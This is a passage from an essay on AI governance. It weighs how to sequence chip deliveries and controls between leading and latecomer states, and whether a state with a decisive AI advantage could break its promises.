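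Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its programme while the United States still had bombs, trusting a future American government to give them up later. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check for secret programmes elsewhere. Each government proposed the sequence that put the larger risk on the other. This doesn't fully explain the failure, since Stalin was already committed to building a bomb and might have rejected any plan that let in inspectors. But when an agreement requires one side to make all its concessions first, the other side has a strong reason to stop halfway.

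In an AI regime, leading states would probably say, as Baruch did, that controls must come first and access afterwards. A fairer sequence would pair the steps. Suppose a latecomer is to receive chips equivalent to 2,500 Nvidia H100s, one share of the reserve described earlier:

| Stage | The latecomer | The leading states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Registers its chips and admits inspectors | Deliver 500 chips and take 20 of its engineers into a licensed project |
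| 2 | Stops unlicensed training and starts enforcing chip controls | Deliver 750 more and grant a vote on the regime's rules |
| 3 | Has its regulator halt a practice run; accepts permanent inspectors | Supervise its first frontier run jointly |
| 4 | Goes on enforcing the controls year after year | Deliver the last 1,250 and issue the full licence |

If the leading states stopped after stage 2, the latecomer would have 1,250 chips, a vote and some trained engineers, and it could stop enforcing the controls. It would still have lost the time its own programme was idle. The method is weakest just before the full licence, which is the last and largest item in the table, because the leading states would be most tempted to stop there. They would have less reason to stop if the latecomer's help remained valuable every year, which is why the latecomer's obligations in stage 4 continue indefinitely.

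### If no penalty can matter

Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Sceptics can build an argument on this idea that would defeat almost every guarantee described so far:

1. AI will at some point give one state such a large advantage that no other state can hurt it or withhold anything it needs.
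2. That state will then prefer to refuse latecomers.
3. No law or device that it accepted earlier will still be able to stop it.
4. Excluded states can foresee all this when they are deciding whether to sign.

If all of this is true, those states should not believe any promise that falls due after the advantage arrives.

AI may or may not produce such an advantage. The three-month lag of open-weight models suggests that no public model gave anyone such a lead in December 2026, but companies may hold stronger models back, and a licensing regime would remove some of the competition. Before it could stop worrying about retaliation, a state would also have to use its models to build factories and weapons and to neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. AI might speed all of that up. The argument is much stronger if this could happen within a year of the first superhuman systems than if it would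 take twenty years.

When a decisive advantage arrives matters as much as whether it arrives, because it does not affect promises that fall due earlier. In the earlier example, the excluded state should stay out if it puts the chance of a decisive advantage within the five years above 32%. If it receives 30 of the 100 when it signs, it could join even if it put that chance at 75%. This assumes that the leading state would otherwise keep its word.

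A dominant state would not necessarily refuse latecomers. States refuse applicants because they fear rivals, and a state that nobody can catch has none. It might let Brazil train an inspected model several generations behind its own, much as a great power tolerates a small neighbour's army. It would probably be most tempted to refuse earlier, when its lead was large enough to weaken any penalties other countries imposed but small enough for a competitor to close. Still, a latecomer admitted by a dominant state would depend on its goodwill, and the state could change its mind without penalty. It might also refuse applicants for safety reasons that nobody could test.

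The sceptic's case is strongest against legal and technical devices. A dominant state could ignore a tribunal, write off a deposit and make chips without locks. Domestic limits might last longer, because an advantage over foreigners does not give a president power over Congress or the courts. The English kings North and Weingast studied were restrained by their own subjects rather than by foreign powers. But a government that could replace soldiers and officials with AI might depend less on its citizens too, and most citizens would probably not press it hard to license a country such as Indonesia.

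Excluded states can foresee the danger, but a country that stayed out and built a second-rate programme would still face the same dominant state a few years later. If it is sure that a dominant state will emerge, it may as well take whatever the regime offers at signature. Countries like the Netherlands and South Korea are exceptions because they could help prevent any state from gaining such a lead. The danger gives them a reason to keep their leverage and demand a great deal in advance.

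Early delivery is therefore the best reply to the sceptic. A dominant state could destroy another country's data centre, but it could not undo the years that country's engineers spent learning to train models, or take back the income and cures those models produced. Leading states will probably refuse to hand over frontier weights or large numbers of chips early, because doing so would reduce their advantage. It is less clear that they would refuse to offer training places, smaller clusters and votes on the rules, since they give up little by sharing these while the regime still needs partners.

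Rivalry between the leading states could also hold them to their commitments, since each can still hurt the other when nobody else can. This helps latecomers only if their admission is part of the bargain. At the United Nations after 1946, the Soviet Union vetoed applicants friendly to the West, and Western governments denied Soviet allies the votes they needed. In December 1955 the two sides accepted a package, and sixteen states joined on one day, among them Italy, Ireland, Hungary and Romania. A Soviet veto kept Japan, which had been in the original package, out for another year. An AI regime could likewise admit qualified applicants in groups that include partners of both Washington and Beijing. But the two might find it easier to agree to admit nobody, particularly if both came to value their shared lead more than their partners' admission.

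The remaining reply is that the leading states could commit themselves while neither is sure of winning. A government that might come second could want rules that protect the loser as insurance, and would accept limits on itself to get them, whereas one that is sure of winning has no use for such rules. If Chinese developers are only about six months behind American ones, as Scher and colleagues roughly estimated, neither government can be confident of leading in 2031, and each could gain from a rule that obliges whoever is ahead to deliver chips and training places on fixed dates. The rule would have to take effect quickly, because whichever state pulled clearly ahead would start looking for a way out of it.
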